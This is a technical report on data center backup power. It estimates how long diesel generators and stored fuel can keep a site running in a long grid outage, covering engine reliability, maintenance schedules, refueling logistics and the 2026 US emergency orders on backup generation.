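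NorthTown's developer says the site's fuel would last more than 24 hours, and the figures in the planning file appear to support this. At the design load of 97.3 MW, the 40 main generators would each run at about 81 percent of their rating and together burn about 6,900 gallons an hour, so the site's 234,000 gallons would last 34 hours. Even with all 40 generators at full output, the fuel would last 28 hours.

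### A 100 MW site and a 1 GW campus

A site with 100 MW of computers and a PUE of 1.2 draws 120 MW. At 262 liters of fuel per MWh, it burns about 31,400 liters, or 31 cubic meters, every hour. Running for 48 hours takes about 1,510 cubic meters, or roughly 400,000 gallons.

A campus with 1 GW of computers and the same PUE needs ten times as much.

| Hours at full load | Fuel for 100 MW of computers | Fuel for 1 GW of computers |
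|---|---|---|
| 12 | 380 m³ | 3,800 m³ |
| 24 | 750 m³ | 7,500 m³ |
| 48 | 1,510 m³ | 15,100 m³ |
| 96 | 3,020 m³ | 30,200 m³ |

The campus's 48-hour supply would fill about six Olympic swimming pools. According to *Diesel Generators*, large sites use tanks of 25,000 to 50,000 gallons. The campus would need 80 of the 50,000-gallon tanks. Each takes up to 1,500 square feet, including the space around it, so together they could cover almost three acres.

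Fuel and tanks are cheap compared with the generators. The chapter puts an installed tank at $2 to $3 per gallon of capacity and delivered diesel at $2.61 per gallon. Extending the supply from 48 to 96 hours would cost the 100 MW site about $2 million, while enough generators for 120 MW would cost $78 million to $124 million, excluding spares. Space, fire rules and keeping that much fuel in good condition are probably bigger obstacles than the price.

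An operator could therefore afford to store several days of fuel, but this is weak evidence that many do. According to the chapter, companies such as Microsoft often design for 72 hours or more, yet Microsoft's fact sheet lists a maximum of 48 hours.

### What shortens the time

The 48-hour figure assumes that the tanks are completely full and that the engines can burn all the fuel. But the pipe that draws fuel from a tank usually ends a little above the bottom, to keep water and sludge out of the engine. Operators also leave some space at the top because diesel expands as it warms.

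*Diesel Generators* seems to allow for this. It recommends storing about 6,000 gallons per megawatt for 72 hours, although an engine at full load would burn only about 5,000. The difference is 16 percent of the tank. The chapter doesn't explain the extra fuel, but deducting about 15 percent is a reasonable starting point for a site with no better information.

Testing can lower the tanks further. Eslami (2025), in *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas*, estimates that each generator runs 50 to 150 hours a year even without grid failures. Microsoft reports only three hours, so practice evidently varies a lot. At 25 percent load, running for 150 hours would use about 38,000 liters, one and a half times the capacity of a 6,500-gallon tank. A site that tests this much has to refill its tanks during the year, and a blackout could come just before a delivery.

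A broken engine can also make the fuel in its own tank unavailable, as at NorthTown. Eslami describes a typical 30 MW site as having 10 to 15 generators with separate tanks, so each early breakdown there could make 7 to 10 percent of the supply unavailable.

Hot weather shortens the time further. Eslami puts the PUE of Texas data centers at 1.3 to 1.5. At 1.5, a site with 100 MW of computers draws 150 MW, and a tank that would last 48 hours at a PUE of 1.2 lasts 38 hours.

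The table combines these effects for the 100 MW site. It uses NorthTown's worst-day PUE of 1.35 for the hot weather.

| Conditions, each added to the ones above | Autonomy |
|---|---|
| Full tanks, all fuel usable, PUE of 1.2 | 48 hours |
| 15 percent of tank capacity empty or out of reach | 41 hours |
| Hot weather, PUE of 1.35 | 36 hours |
| A tenth of the remaining fuel stuck beside broken engines | 33 hours |

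A site calculated to have 48 hours of fuel could therefore run out after about 36 hours, even if nothing very unusual goes wrong.

This kind of table can't account for bad fuel, which can stop an engine while the tank is still full. Stored diesel slowly oxidizes, and microbes grow where water collects at the bottom of a tank. The resulting sludge blocks filters, often only after the engine has run long enough to stir it up. Diesel can also turn to gel in cold weather, and biodiesel blends generally gel at higher temperatures than ordinary diesel. *Diesel Generators* notes that diesel sold in Minnesota can contain up to 20 percent biodiesel in summer but only 5 percent in winter. A standby tank filled in July may still hold the summer blend in January. Records of fuel tests and filtering are the best evidence that the fuel will work when needed.

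Engines with modern exhaust treatment also use diesel exhaust fluid, which reduces nitrogen oxides. The chapter's yearly costs imply about 3.6 gallons of it per MWh, or one gallon for every 19 of diesel. The 100 MW site would need about 21,000 gallons for 48 hours. If the engines' controls cut power when the fluid runs out, a site could stop while it still has diesel. Most of Virginia's generators have Tier 2 engines, which usually don't need the fluid.

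### What lengthens the time

Most sites draw less than their design load. Newkirk and colleagues found that servers training AI models average 70 to 80 percent of the maximum power their manufacturer lists. In the study's model, a server with eight GPUs averages 7.3 kW and peaks at 8.5 kW. The power system has to cover the peak on one of the hottest days of the year, plus a 5 percent margin. Even without allowing for milder weather, the average load is about 82 percent of the design load, so stored fuel would last about 20 percent longer than it would at the design load.

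An operator can gain much more time by deliberately reducing the load. How much depends on what happens to the engines. Suppose the 120 MW site has 50 generators of 3 MW each, enough to carry the load with ten spares. With all 50 running, the site's burn rate in cubic meters per hour is:

burn rate = 0.079 × engines running + 0.236 × load in MW

The first part is the fuel that keeps the engines turning, which stays the same however little power they supply. This fuel is about an eighth of the total at full load, but its share rises to well over half if the site cuts its load to 10 percent and leaves all 50 engines on.

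Shutting down the engines that the site no longer needs removes most of this waste. The table compares the two approaches, both starting with 1,510 cubic meters of usable fuel. In the last column, the remaining engines run at about 80 percent of their rating, which leaves some spare capacity in case one fails.

| Load | All 50 engines running | Unneeded engines off |
|---|---|---|
| 120 MW (100%) | 47 hours | 47 hours (50 engines) |
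| 60 MW (50%) | 84 hours (3.5 days) | 94 hours (3.9 days, 25 engines) |
| 30 MW (25%) | 137 hours (5.7 days) | 187 hours (7.8 days, 13 engines) |
| 12 MW (10%) | 223 hours (9.3 days) | 469 hours (19.5 days, 5 engines) |

Cutting the load to a quarter makes the fuel last about three times as long with every engine on, and about four times as long with only 13 running. At a tenth of the load, the fuel lasts nine days with every engine on and almost twenty with only the engines needed. Running a sixth engine at 12 MW for safety would shorten the run by only about 11 hours.

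Running fewer engines is also better for the engines. *Diesel Generators* gives their workable range as 30 to 100 percent of rated output and their best range as 70 to 100 percent. Long periods at lower loads can cause "wet stacking", in which unburned fuel and soot build up in the exhaust. If all 50 engines shared 12 MW, each would run at only 8 percent of its rated output.

The last column assumes that any engine can draw on all the fuel. If each engine has its own tank, the five that stay on would empty theirs in 47 hours, with the other 45 tanks still full. Staff could then start another five engines or pump fuel from the idle tanks. At NorthTown, starting other engines would also mean moving the computing work, because each generator serves a particular hall. The site could run two of its eight halls until their fuel was low, then move the work to the next two. Four shifts would use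 nearly all the fuel, but each would require a careful restart of computers and cooling without grid power.

The effect on computing depends on how the operator cuts the load. Mughees and colleagues reported that a training site whose GPUs sit idle can still draw 20 to 25 percent of its peak power. A site could reach a quarter of its load by pausing every job, but it would then burn fuel for a week while doing no useful work. If the operator switches off three quarters of the servers instead, the site draws about the same power and the remaining servers keep working. Getting down to 10 percent requires switching servers off.

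Reducing the load makes the fuel last longer but doesn't add much to the total computing the site can do. The fuel in the example can produce about 5,600 MWh, whether the site uses it in two days or twenty. Slowing the chips can get somewhat more work out of each unit of energy, but the main benefit is the extra running time. This is valuable for a service that has to keep answering requests, but less so for a training run that needs all its GPUs at once.

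How long the fuel lasts also depends on when managers cut the load. If the 100 MW site cuts its load to a quarter immediately, its fuel lasts 7.8 days. If managers first wait 24 hours at full load to see whether the grid returns, the total falls to 4.8 days. They have to make this choice when they know least about how long the blackout will last.

### Emergency orders and fuel used before a blackout

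A site may have burned some of its fuel before the grid fails. This became more likely in the United States in 2026, when the federal government began authorizing grid operators to call on customers' backup generators during power shortages.

In December 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright raised the idea of using backup generators, complaining that 35 GW of them were "just sitting there", according to *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026). On 22 January 2026, as a winter storm approached, he asked grid operators to prepare to use them. The announcement, *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern* (2026), put the unused capacity at more than 35 GW nationwide.

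A department official told Inside Climate News that this total covers both data centers and industrial sites (*Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*). The total looks low compared with the 27 GW permitted at Virginia's data centers alone, but that figure includes spares, and the department may have counted only capacity it thought the grid could use.

The Energy Information Administration, the department's statistics agency, wrote in *Backup Generator Data Integration* (2026), a letter sent three weeks after Wright's request, that it had found no authoritative, comprehensive source on backup generator capacity. It estimated that its survey of US generators could be missing several hundred to more than a thousand units. At Virginia's average size of 2.6 MW, a thousand units would add 2.6 GW, so the missing units alone wouldn't explain the mismatch.

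The agency tried to fill the gap by requiring state offices to submit their air permit data. The attorneys general of ten states and the District of Columbia objected in *Comments of the Attorneys General of Maine, California, Colorado, Delaware* (2026), arguing that the agency has no legal power to demand the data. Until someone completes a proper count, 35 GW is best treated as a rough estimate of what might be available to the grid.

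The orders rely on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary direct the use of power equipment in an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* reports that seven grid operators requested and received orders covering backup generators during the winter. The Energy Department issued seven more orders in summer 2026.

The orders mostly gave PJM permission to use backup generators, and the generators stayed off. *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), dated 3 July, let PJM call on the generators only when it would otherwise have to cut off customers. It exempted generators that serve critical needs, such as hospitals and emergency call centers. PJM never used its winter authority, the Cape Gazette reported. On the evening of 2 July, conditions "nearly compelled" it to use its summer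 authority.

The clearest case of actual use was in Florida, where more than 100 organizations ran about 300 MW of backup generators during a cold snap on 2 February, according to the department's fact sheet *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* (2026). That is less than 1 percent of 35 GW. The fact sheet names only Publix grocery stores as users, so it isn't evidence that data centers took part. The Congressional Research Service called the overall extent of use unclear.

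If grid operators use this authority more often, sites could have less fuel available in a blackout. The four-day July order didn't require sites to keep a minimum reserve. A site that ran its generators for four hours on each of those evenings would have burned 16 hours of fuel, which is a third of a 48-hour supply and more than all of a 12-hour one. Tankers could normally refill the tanks between runs, but the grid might fail before they arrive. A blackout is most likely during the same heat or cold that leads to such orders.

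The fuel left partway through an outage is the starting amount, minus what has been burned, plus any deliveries. A site that started with 48 hours of fuel and has run for ten hours without a delivery has 38 hours left at the same load.

It is important to check why generators ran, because a run that follows a government order may have another cause. Diesel generators at a data center in Sterling, Virginia, apparently the off-grid site that Axios covered, ran for nearly 24 hours on 16 and 17 July 2026, starting two days after the department issued another order for PJM's region that covered backup generators. Vantage, the operator, attributed the run to a power failure, as Williams (2026) reported in *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*. Virginia's environmental regulator likewise described an emergency that had taken the site's main power source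 offline, so the diesels were providing ordinary backup power.

Vantage would have to publish the site's load, any fuel deliveries, and the tank levels before and after the run to show whether stored fuel alone covered it.

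## How long the generators themselves keep working

With unlimited fuel, a site runs until too many engines are broken down or stopped for service. A well-maintained standby engine runs for about 1,100 hours, or six and a half weeks, before it fails. A site with 44 of them can therefore expect its first breakdown after about 25 hours. After that, how long the computers stay on depends on how many spare engines the site has and how quickly mechanics can repair the failed ones.

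### Run ratings

Manufacturers give the same engine several power ratings, depending on how hard and how long the buyer plans to run it. The international standard ISO 8528-1 defines these four:

| Rating | Load allowed | Running time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Constant, at the full rating | No limit |
| Prime | Varying, averaging up to 70% over 24 hours | No limit |
| Limited-time | Full rating | 500 hours a year |
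| Emergency standby | Varying, averaging up to 70% over 24 hours | 200 hours a year |

An engine running nonstop would reach 200 hours in just over eight days and 500 hours in three weeks. These limits reflect how the manufacturer expects customers to use the engine, and nothing switches it off when it reaches them. Data Center Dynamics' *Generator rating is not all its cracked up to be* says that "no limit" also allows for maintenance breaks, so even a continuous rating doesn't mean that an engine can run for months without stopping.

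The Uptime Institute is stricter about sites at its top two levels, Tier III and Tier IV, and requires engines with no limit on consecutive hours at the load they must carry. Matuseski's *Data Center Continuous (DCC) Ratings* explains that the institute accepts either an ISO continuous rating or a manufacturer's letter stating that a particular generator can run at a particular site for an unlimited time. Matuseski works for the engine maker Cummins, which sells generators with its own unlimited rating for data centers. ISO added a data center rating in 2018, but Matuseski considers it unsuitable for these Tiers because it assumes a reliable grid.

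The opinion piece in Data Center Dynamics calls some of these letters "a cheat", because manufacturers have issued them for prime-rated engines at 100 percent load instead of 70 percent. But it says this seldom causes trouble, since most sites run well below full load and have spare engines. NorthTown's main generators would carry 81 percent load on the worst day, which is over the limit for an ISO prime or standby rating, and about 68 percent in average weather, which is just under it.

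Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets in Tier III and Tier IV* (2013) says the company's standby generators will supply power for the whole of an outage, although Caterpillar expects them to run for no more than 500 hours a year. The company warns that running them beyond their rating can mean earlier servicing and overhauls, and it advises customers to plan how they would service engines one at a time during a long outage.

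A rating is good evidence that an engine can carry a certain load without overheating or wearing out early. It doesn't show how likely the engine is to break down, so two sites whose generators have the same rating could have very different chances of lasting a month.

### Servicing engines during an outage

Caterpillar's *Maintenance Intervals* (2009) covers a family of large diesel generators. Standby engines normally follow a calendar schedule, with an oil change once a year, but in a long outage running hours matter more. The table lists the main tasks from the schedule for engines that run regularly.

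| Running hours | Days of nonstop running | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10 | Check belts and hoses, clean the radiator, test the coolant additive, take an oil sample |
| 500 | 21 | Change the oil and oil filters, test the coolant |
| 1,000 | 42 | Replace the fuel filters, clean the crankcase breathers, test the safety shutoffs |
| 2,000 | 83 | Inspect the turbocharger, engine mounts and vibration damper |
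| 4,000 | 167 | Adjust the valves and fuel injectors |
| 6,000 | 250 | Change long-life coolant, inspect the water pump and starter motor |
| 7,500 | 313 | Overhaul the cylinder heads |
| 15,000 or 22,500, depending on the model | 625 or 938 | Overhaul the whole engine |

The overhaul times are for engines running at about 1,800 revolutions per minute, the usual speed in the United States, and at around 60 percent load. Caterpillar considers fuel burned a better guide than hours to when an overhaul is due, so at 80 percent load, an engine would burn about 28 percent more fuel per hour and reach its first overhaul after roughly eight months instead of ten. *Diesel Generators* puts the first major overhaul at up to 40,000 hours. Even on Caterpillar's shorter schedule, an engine that starts in good condition won't need an overhaul in the first few months.

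The first limit is the oil, which is due for a change every 500 hours with a standard oil pan, every 250 hours with a shallow one, and every 1,000 hours with a deep one. An engine can keep running past its interval, but wear and the risk of a breakdown increase.

While an engine is running, staff can check oil and coolant levels, read the pressure across the filters, drain water from the fuel tank and take oil samples. They have to stop it to change the oil, replace belts, adjust valves or do an overhaul. For an oil change, they drain the oil while it is still warm, fit new filters and refill the engine. They then idle it for two minutes, stop it again and wait at least ten minutes before checking the level.

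With one spare engine, a site can change the oil in each engine in turn while the others carry the load. A site with 44 engines would have to change the oil in one of them about every 11 hours. In US Army Corps of Engineers records of 304 backup generators, scheduled maintenance took 1.7 hours on average, so one crew could keep up. But a site with only one spare has none left while an engine is being serviced. If one of the four remaining engines in a NorthTown hall failed during those 1.7 hours, the hall would be short of power. The chance of that is about 0.6 percent for each service.

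Maintenance supplies are modest compared with the fuel. The largest engine in Caterpillar's manual holds 405 liters of oil in a standard pan, so changing the oil in 44 of them would take about 18,000 liters every three weeks. The site also needs filters, coolant, belts and storage for used oil. Finding people to do the work may be harder, because Caterpillar reserves valve adjustments for qualified staff and tests of the safety shutoffs for authorized technicians or its dealers. In a regional blackout, nearby hospitals and data centers could all be calling the same dealer.

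### How often engines fail

The best reliability figures come from studies for the US military. *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security* (Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket, 2020) and *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems* (Marqusee and Stringer, 2023) use records from several groups of generators. Mean time to failure, the total running time divided by the number of failures while running, matters most in a long outage. Older industry figures often use calendar time instead of running time, which makes standby engines look far too reliable because an engine that is off most of the year has little chance to fail.

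| Generators | Size | Years of records, all engines added together | Failed to start | Mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong buildings, poorly maintained | 80 to 1,500 kW | 790 | 1.65% | 61 hours |
| US nuclear plants | Mostly 250 kW to 5 MW | 1,790 | 0.3% | 636 hours |
| Doctoral study supported by the US Navy | 10 to 2,000 kW | 1,281 | About 0.13% | 1,662 hours |
| PowerSecure, a commercial operator | 125 to 2,800 kW | 5,327 | 0.94% | 942 hours |

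The doctoral study's failure-to-start rate is a rough estimate, because the records gave the number of attempted starts for only 35 of the 239 engines. Marqusee and Stringer combined the last two groups to get an average of about 1,100 hours for well-maintained engines, with a plausible range of 800 to 2,400. They also recommend PowerSecure's failure-to-start rate, which is close to the 1 percent assumed earlier for NorthTown.

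Maintenance greatly affects reliability. A well-maintained engine has about a 2 percent chance of failing during its first day of running, compared with about 33 percent for one like those in Hong Kong. Monthly starts alone won't reveal this difference, because both engines would start at least 98 times in 100.

Planning models can overlook engine failures after startup. Looney, Weathers and Judson (2026), in *Readiness-Constrained Pre-Islanding Dispatch for Military Microgrids*, modeled a military base that has to run without the grid for 14 days. Their basic calculation works out how many engines are likely to start, then assumes those engines run for the full two weeks. They found that a high chance of starting isn't enough to ensure power, because failures during the run sharply reduce the chance of lasting the two weeks.

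These samples only partly resemble data center engines. Two projects in Oil & Gas Watch's *Data centers raced to beat Virginia's new clean air law* (2026) are typical of new sites. One would have 280 generators totaling 840 MW (3 MW each), and the other would have 129 totaling 349 MW (2.7 MW each). Engines of this size are at or just above the top of the PowerSecure range. The doctoral study found no significant effect of size up to 2 MW, and Marqusee and Stringer recommend their 1,100-hour figure for packaged generators of up to 4 MW. The nuclear group includes bigger engines with a shorter time to failure, but many of them have a different design and start on compressed air. So 1,100 hours is a reasonable figure for a data center, though a large operator's own records would be better.

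### The chance of still having enough engines

Marqusee and Stringer estimate the chance that one engine is still running after *t* hours, if nobody repairs it, as:

S(*t*) = availability × (1 − chance of failing to start) × e^(−*t* / mean time to failure)

Availability is the chance that the engine isn't out for repair or service when the grid fails. With the recommended values of 99.5 percent availability, a 0.94 percent chance of failing to start and a mean of 1,100 hours to failure, the chance that an engine starts and is still running is 94 percent after two days, 85 percent after seven and 51 percent after thirty.

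The table assumes a site with 44 engines that needs 40 of them at full load, where any engine can supply any part of the site. The rows without repairs use the binomial formula given earlier for start failures, with 1 − S as the failure rate. The rows with repairs assume that each failed engine returns to service after 37 hours on average, the figure from the Corps of Engineers records, and that mechanics can work on several at once.

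| | After 2 days | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of engines still working, no repairs | 41.5 | 37.2 | 22.5 |
| Full load: at least 40 engines working, no repairs | 90% | 17% | Almost zero |
| Full load: at least 40 working at that moment, with repairs | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Full load: never fewer than 40 up to then, with repairs | 98% | 87% | 50% |
| Half load: at least 20 working, no repairs | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 82% |

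Four spare engines are therefore plenty for a weekend but not for a week without mechanics. With repairs, the site has about an even chance of getting through a month without running short of engines. A shortage would usually be of one engine and would last about nine hours on average.

A site that is short of engines can keep some of its servers running if the operator switches off others in time. Each missing engine reduces the load the site can carry by 2.5 percent of the full load. Without repairs, the site could still carry about 93 percent of its load on average after a week and 56 percent after a month. If nobody reduces the load, the remaining engines can overload and trip one after another.

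Halving the load from the start helps more than any realistic number of spares. The half-load row assumes that every working engine stays on. If the operator ran only 24 engines at a time and started another whenever one failed, the chance of lasting 30 days without repairs would rise from 82 to about 98 percent, because engines that are off don't accumulate running hours.

The layout of the site matters almost as much as the number of spares. At NorthTown, engines can't be shared between halls. After seven days at the design load without repairs, any one hall would have an 83 percent chance of still having the four working engines it needs, but the chance that all eight halls would have them is only 22 percent. If the same 40 engines fed a shared system, the chance of having the 32 needed would be 85 percent.

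Marqusee and colleagues found a similar pattern at military bases. After 14 days, 13 to 25 percent of buildings with one generator each would have no power, while a large base with a shared system would have to cut at most 1.5 percent of its load. But one fault in a shared system's common wiring or controls can affect everything connected to it.

The results depend heavily on the mean time to failure. If it is 800 hours, the chance of still having 40 working engines after seven days without repairs is 4 percent instead of 17, and if it is 2,400 hours, the chance is 72 percent. If the engines were as poorly maintained as those in Hong Kong, fewer than half would still be running after two days. *Diesel Generators* gives a mean time to failure of 6,000 to 15,000 hours for engines in continuous service, but doesn't cite a dataset. At 10,000 hours, the chance of still having 40 working engines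 would be 99 percent after a week and 70 percent after a month.

That last figure may be more plausible than it looks. The military studies assume that an engine is as likely to fail in its 500th hour as in its fifth, but standby engines usually run for less than 100 hours a year, mostly in short stints. If many faults appear soon after an engine starts, the engines that get through the first day could last much longer than the formula predicts. Marqusee and Stringer intended their figures for outages of up to two weeks, so the 30-day results are the least certain. Sites that have run on generators for months provide a better test.

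The assumption about repairs matters just as much. The 37-hour average includes getting parts and people to the site, but it leaves out one repair that took nearly 2,000 hours, and most of the records come from times when the grid was working. Marqusee and Stringer recommend assuming that a failed engine stays out of service until the grid returns, unless someone has checked that parts and staff will be available. They also note that some emergency support contracts limit when technicians will come. A large data center with its own mechanics and a store of parts should do better than the rows without repairs, but its results will move closer to those rows once it runs out of a part that only the dealer can supply.

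### Bad fuel

The calculations above don't account for several engines failing together. Contaminated diesel is one of the most likely causes of such failures. Engines that share a tank can clog within hours of each other. Steve Fairfax, a reliability engineer quoted in Data Center Knowledge, considers engines that fail to keep running a bigger problem than engines that fail to start, and names fuel quality as a key factor.

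Operators often top up a diesel tank without ever emptying it, so some very old fuel can remain at the bottom. Fairfax compares this to a solera, in which winemakers age wine by blending new with old. The old fuel may not matter in a normal year, but in a long outage the engines eventually draw the tank down to that layer, and a fast delivery into a nearly empty tank can stir it up.

The microbes that grow in stored diesel can also corrode the tank, according to Warren Forensics, an engineering consultancy. Diesel starts to form wax when it cools to its cloud point, and according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Five more reasons generators fail when you need them the most*, keeping outdoor tanks above that temperature may not be possible in very cold regions.

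The first sign of a clogging fuel filter is usually a growing pressure difference across it, which is why Caterpillar lists this as a daily check. The engine then struggles to hold its speed under load, loses power and finally stops. If a new filter restores power but clogs again within hours, the fuel is the likely cause. Water or sludge in a sample from the bottom of the tank would support this. Dirty fuel can also wear out the injectors, and the engine then runs badly even on clean fuel.

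An engine running on dirty fuel might use several fuel filters in a day, so a site can't rely on a 1,000-hour replacement interval to work out how many it needs in an emergency. Some engines have paired filters with a valve between them, so staff can change one while fuel flows through the other. On other engines, staff have to stop the engine to change a filter. Sites can reduce the risk of clogged filters by pumping stored fuel through a separate cleaning system before an outage and by emptying and cleaning the tank every few years.

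Some newer engines have particulate filters that trap soot and burn it off once the exhaust is hot enough. The European data center association, EUDCA, warns that repeated starts without enough running time or load eventually block these filters. A site that tests its engines often but briefly could therefore begin an outage with partly blocked filters.

### Permit limits on running hours

US federal rules don't limit how long a standby generator may run in an emergency, such as a grid failure. The Environmental Protection Agency's limit of 100 hours a year applies to other uses, according to NEMA, a trade association of electrical equipment makers.

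State and local permits can be tighter, and some limit total emissions over a year. The 840 MW project in Virginia applied to emit up to 96 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. At the maximum rate the federal Tier 2 engine standard allows, its engines would reach that total after about 16 hours at full output. The permit's wording determines whether emergency running counts toward such a limit.

Even where emergency hours count toward the legal limit, the engines could keep running past it, but the operator would risk a fine or have to ask the regulator for a waiver. A federal emergency order can protect an operator from penalties for emissions caused by following the order. In a blackout that threatened hospitals and water supplies, regulators would probably have more urgent concerns than a data center's yearly emissions. Neighbors might still object to weeks of noise and smoke.

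## Getting more fuel delivered

A site drawing 120 MW needs about one tanker of diesel an hour to keep running once its tanks are empty. Suppliers can often deliver that much when the outage is local. When a whole region loses power, every site with a generator orders fuel at once, from terminals that may have no power. A large cluster of data centers would then probably get only part of the fuel it needs.

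### Refueling contracts

A refueling contract commits a supplier to deliver fuel during an outage. Five terms largely determine how much it is worth:

- The response time is how soon the first truck must arrive after an order.
- The guaranteed volume is how much fuel the supplier must bring each day. Without one, a single truck could satisfy the contract.
- Priority is the customer's place in the supplier's queue.
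- Dedicated stock or trucks are ones the supplier holds for that customer, usually for a standby fee called a retainer.
- A force majeure clause excuses the supplier when something outside its control, such as a hurricane, prevents delivery.

Operators rarely publish these terms. Microsoft, for example, gives no volumes or response times for its contracts. Government contracts are easier to examine. The North Carolina Department of Administration's *Emergency Source Fuels*, a contract that state agencies can order from, requires delivery within 24 hours of a purchase order. The supplier must also bring pumping equipment if the customer asks.

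A 24-hour response time is too slow for a site with only the 12 hours of fuel that a Tier certificate requires, even if staff order fuel as soon as the grid fails. A site with 48 hours of fuel would have to order before its tanks were half empty. It would also need the supplier to guarantee a volume of fuel, because one truckload would run a 120 MW site for only one more hour.

Some contracts cover transport but not the fuel. A North Carolina emergency management tender listed by BidNet Direct requires delivery anywhere in the state at any hour, but the contractor collects the fuel from the state's other vendors. The state pays for waiting time after the first two hours, so it evidently expects queues. The Florida Division of Emergency Management, by contrast, sought fuel, equipment and staff together, and warned bidders that disasters "can and will impact fuel availability".

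Having several suppliers protects a site if one of them runs out of trucks, but it helps much less if they all load at the same terminal. Some sites have only one supplier. SAM Daily's *Generator Fuel Maintenance and Delivery* (2024) lists a federal tender that would give one company both the fuel maintenance and the deliveries for a data center in Austin, Texas.

US government guidance for critical communications sites relies mainly on stored fuel. *Resilient Power Best Practices*, from the federal cybersecurity and infrastructure agency (CISA), sets targets of three days of power at its lowest level of resilience, seven at the next and at least 30 at the two highest. It recommends storing enough fuel on site to meet the target and knowing the alternatives if a delivery contract fails. Thirty days of fuel for the 120 MW site would be about 22,600 cubic meters, 15 times its 48-hour supply.

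### How many trucks it takes

A tanker carries about 30 cubic meters, or 8,000 gallons. The table uses the burn rate given earlier, 262 liters per MWh, and an assumed four-hour round trip per truck, including loading and unloading.

| Load | Fuel per hour | Tankers per hour | Tankers per day | Trucks in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 MW (100 MW of computers) | 31 m³ | 1 | 25 | 5 |
| 500 MW | 131 m³ | 4 | 105 | 18 |
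| 1,200 MW (1 GW of computers) | 314 m³ | 10 | 252 | 42 |
| 4,140 MW (Northern Virginia in 2024) | 1,085 m³ | 36 | 868 | 145 |
| 6,430 MW (the two Virginia clusters in the July 2026 event, at maximum load) | 1,685 m³ | 56 | 1,348 | 225 |

Fuel companies get similar results. Mansfield Energy's *The Fuel Equation Behind Data Center Reliability* (2025), the source of the Northern Virginia load, estimated that the area's more than 300 data centers would need nearly 7 million gallons a day, or 40 trucks an hour. In *Refueling Diesel*, Kelly calculated that a 500 MW site would need 219 tankers to replace 48 hours of fuel, slightly more than the table implies because he assumed a higher burn rate.

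*US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) covers the July order that let PJM call on backup generators as a last resort. If PJM had called on all of Northern Virginia's data centers for four hours, they would have needed about 145 tankers to replace the fuel. The grid would still have been up, so the fuel terminals would have had power to load the tankers.

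The number of unloading points at a site can limit how fast fuel is delivered. If each truck takes an hour to check in, connect and unload, the 120 MW site needs two unloading points, because one couldn't quite keep up. The 1 GW campus needs at least 11 in constant use. Sites like NorthTown are slower to refill because their fuel is in dozens of separate tanks. If each tank had room for 4,000 gallons, a driver would have to connect to two tanks to deliver one load.

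Terminals, the depots where tankers fill up, can also limit deliveries. Kelly's *Clustered Demand and the Supply Chain Crunch* gives a loading time of 10 to 20 minutes per truck and uses the example of a terminal that loads four to six trucks an hour. Supplying Northern Virginia's 2024 load would take the full output of six to nine such terminals. But each loading bay can fill three to six trucks an hour at those speeds, so the example fits a terminal with one or two bays, and large terminals have more.

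If the terminals have power, trucks and drivers are likely to run short first. Keeping 145 trucks moving around the clock takes at least 290 drivers on 12-hour shifts, and the drivers may have emergencies at home. A blackout would free some trucks, since filling stations can't pump fuel without power, but hospitals and water plants would need them too.

A site doesn't need every truck to arrive. Deliveries that cover part of the burn rate still extend the time it can run:

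running time = usable fuel ÷ (burn rate − delivery rate)

This table applies the formula to a site with 48 hours of usable fuel that stays at full load.

| Share of the needed fuel that arrives | Deliveries begin at once | Deliveries begin after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| 25% | 64 hours | 56 hours |
| 50% | 96 hours | 72 hours |
| 75% | 192 hours | 120 hours |
| 100% | No fuel limit | No fuel limit |

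Reducing the load makes both the stored fuel and each delivery last longer. If the 120 MW site cut its load to a quarter and shut down the engines it didn't need, one tanker would last it almost four hours. It would then need six or seven trucks a day instead of 25.

### Where the fuel comes from

Diesel usually travels from a refinery through a pipeline to a terminal, and then by road to the data center. A long blackout can disrupt every stage of this route.

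| Stage, starting from the site | Electricity | Open roads | Communications | Payment systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unloading | From the site's generators, for its pumps | Yes | To direct trucks to the right tank | No |
| Tanker and driver | No, but the truck needs fuel | Yes | To receive orders and routes | To buy fuel on the road |
| Terminal | Yes, for pumps and controls | For trucks and staff | To confirm orders | To check the buyer's account |
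| Pipeline | Yes, at most pumping stations | For staff | To control pumps and valves remotely | To schedule and bill shipments |
| Refinery | Yes, though many generate some of their own | For staff and supplies | To coordinate shipments | To buy crude oil and sell fuel |

Terminals are the most worrying stage in the first few days. Their tanks normally hold enough fuel to keep loading trucks for a while after a pipeline stops, but the loading pumps need power. Kelly wrote in *The Diesel Supplier Trap* that many Texas terminals and refineries lost power for days in recent storms, so hospitals waited for fuel that nobody could pump. A terminal with its own generator and enough staff could avoid this, so operators should ask their suppliers which terminals have generators.

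Pipelines and refineries matter more as the outage goes on. A refinery that loses power suddenly can take days to restart safely after electricity returns. Computer failures can also stop the flow of fuel. In May 2021, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline's business systems led the company to shut down the main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast for about five days, although the grid was working.

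### Who gets fuel first

In a shortage, hospitals, emergency services and water utilities generally get fuel before data centers. Whether a data center has any legal priority depends on the country, and often on what its computers are used for.

The UK government can override private fuel contracts. Under the Bulk Distribution Scheme, it can direct fuel companies to deliver first to critical services such as emergency services, utilities and public transport, according to *Summary of response tools in the National Emergency Plan for Fuel*, from the energy department (DESNZ). Rail Delivery Group's *Planning for and Responding to National Fuel Shortages* (2026) lists the tankers that supply the emergency services first, followed by the emergency services' own stocks and a set of filling stations reserved for priority users. Ministers can order suppliers to deliver less than their contracts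 require to everyone else. Even organizations on the priority list are not guaranteed fuel.

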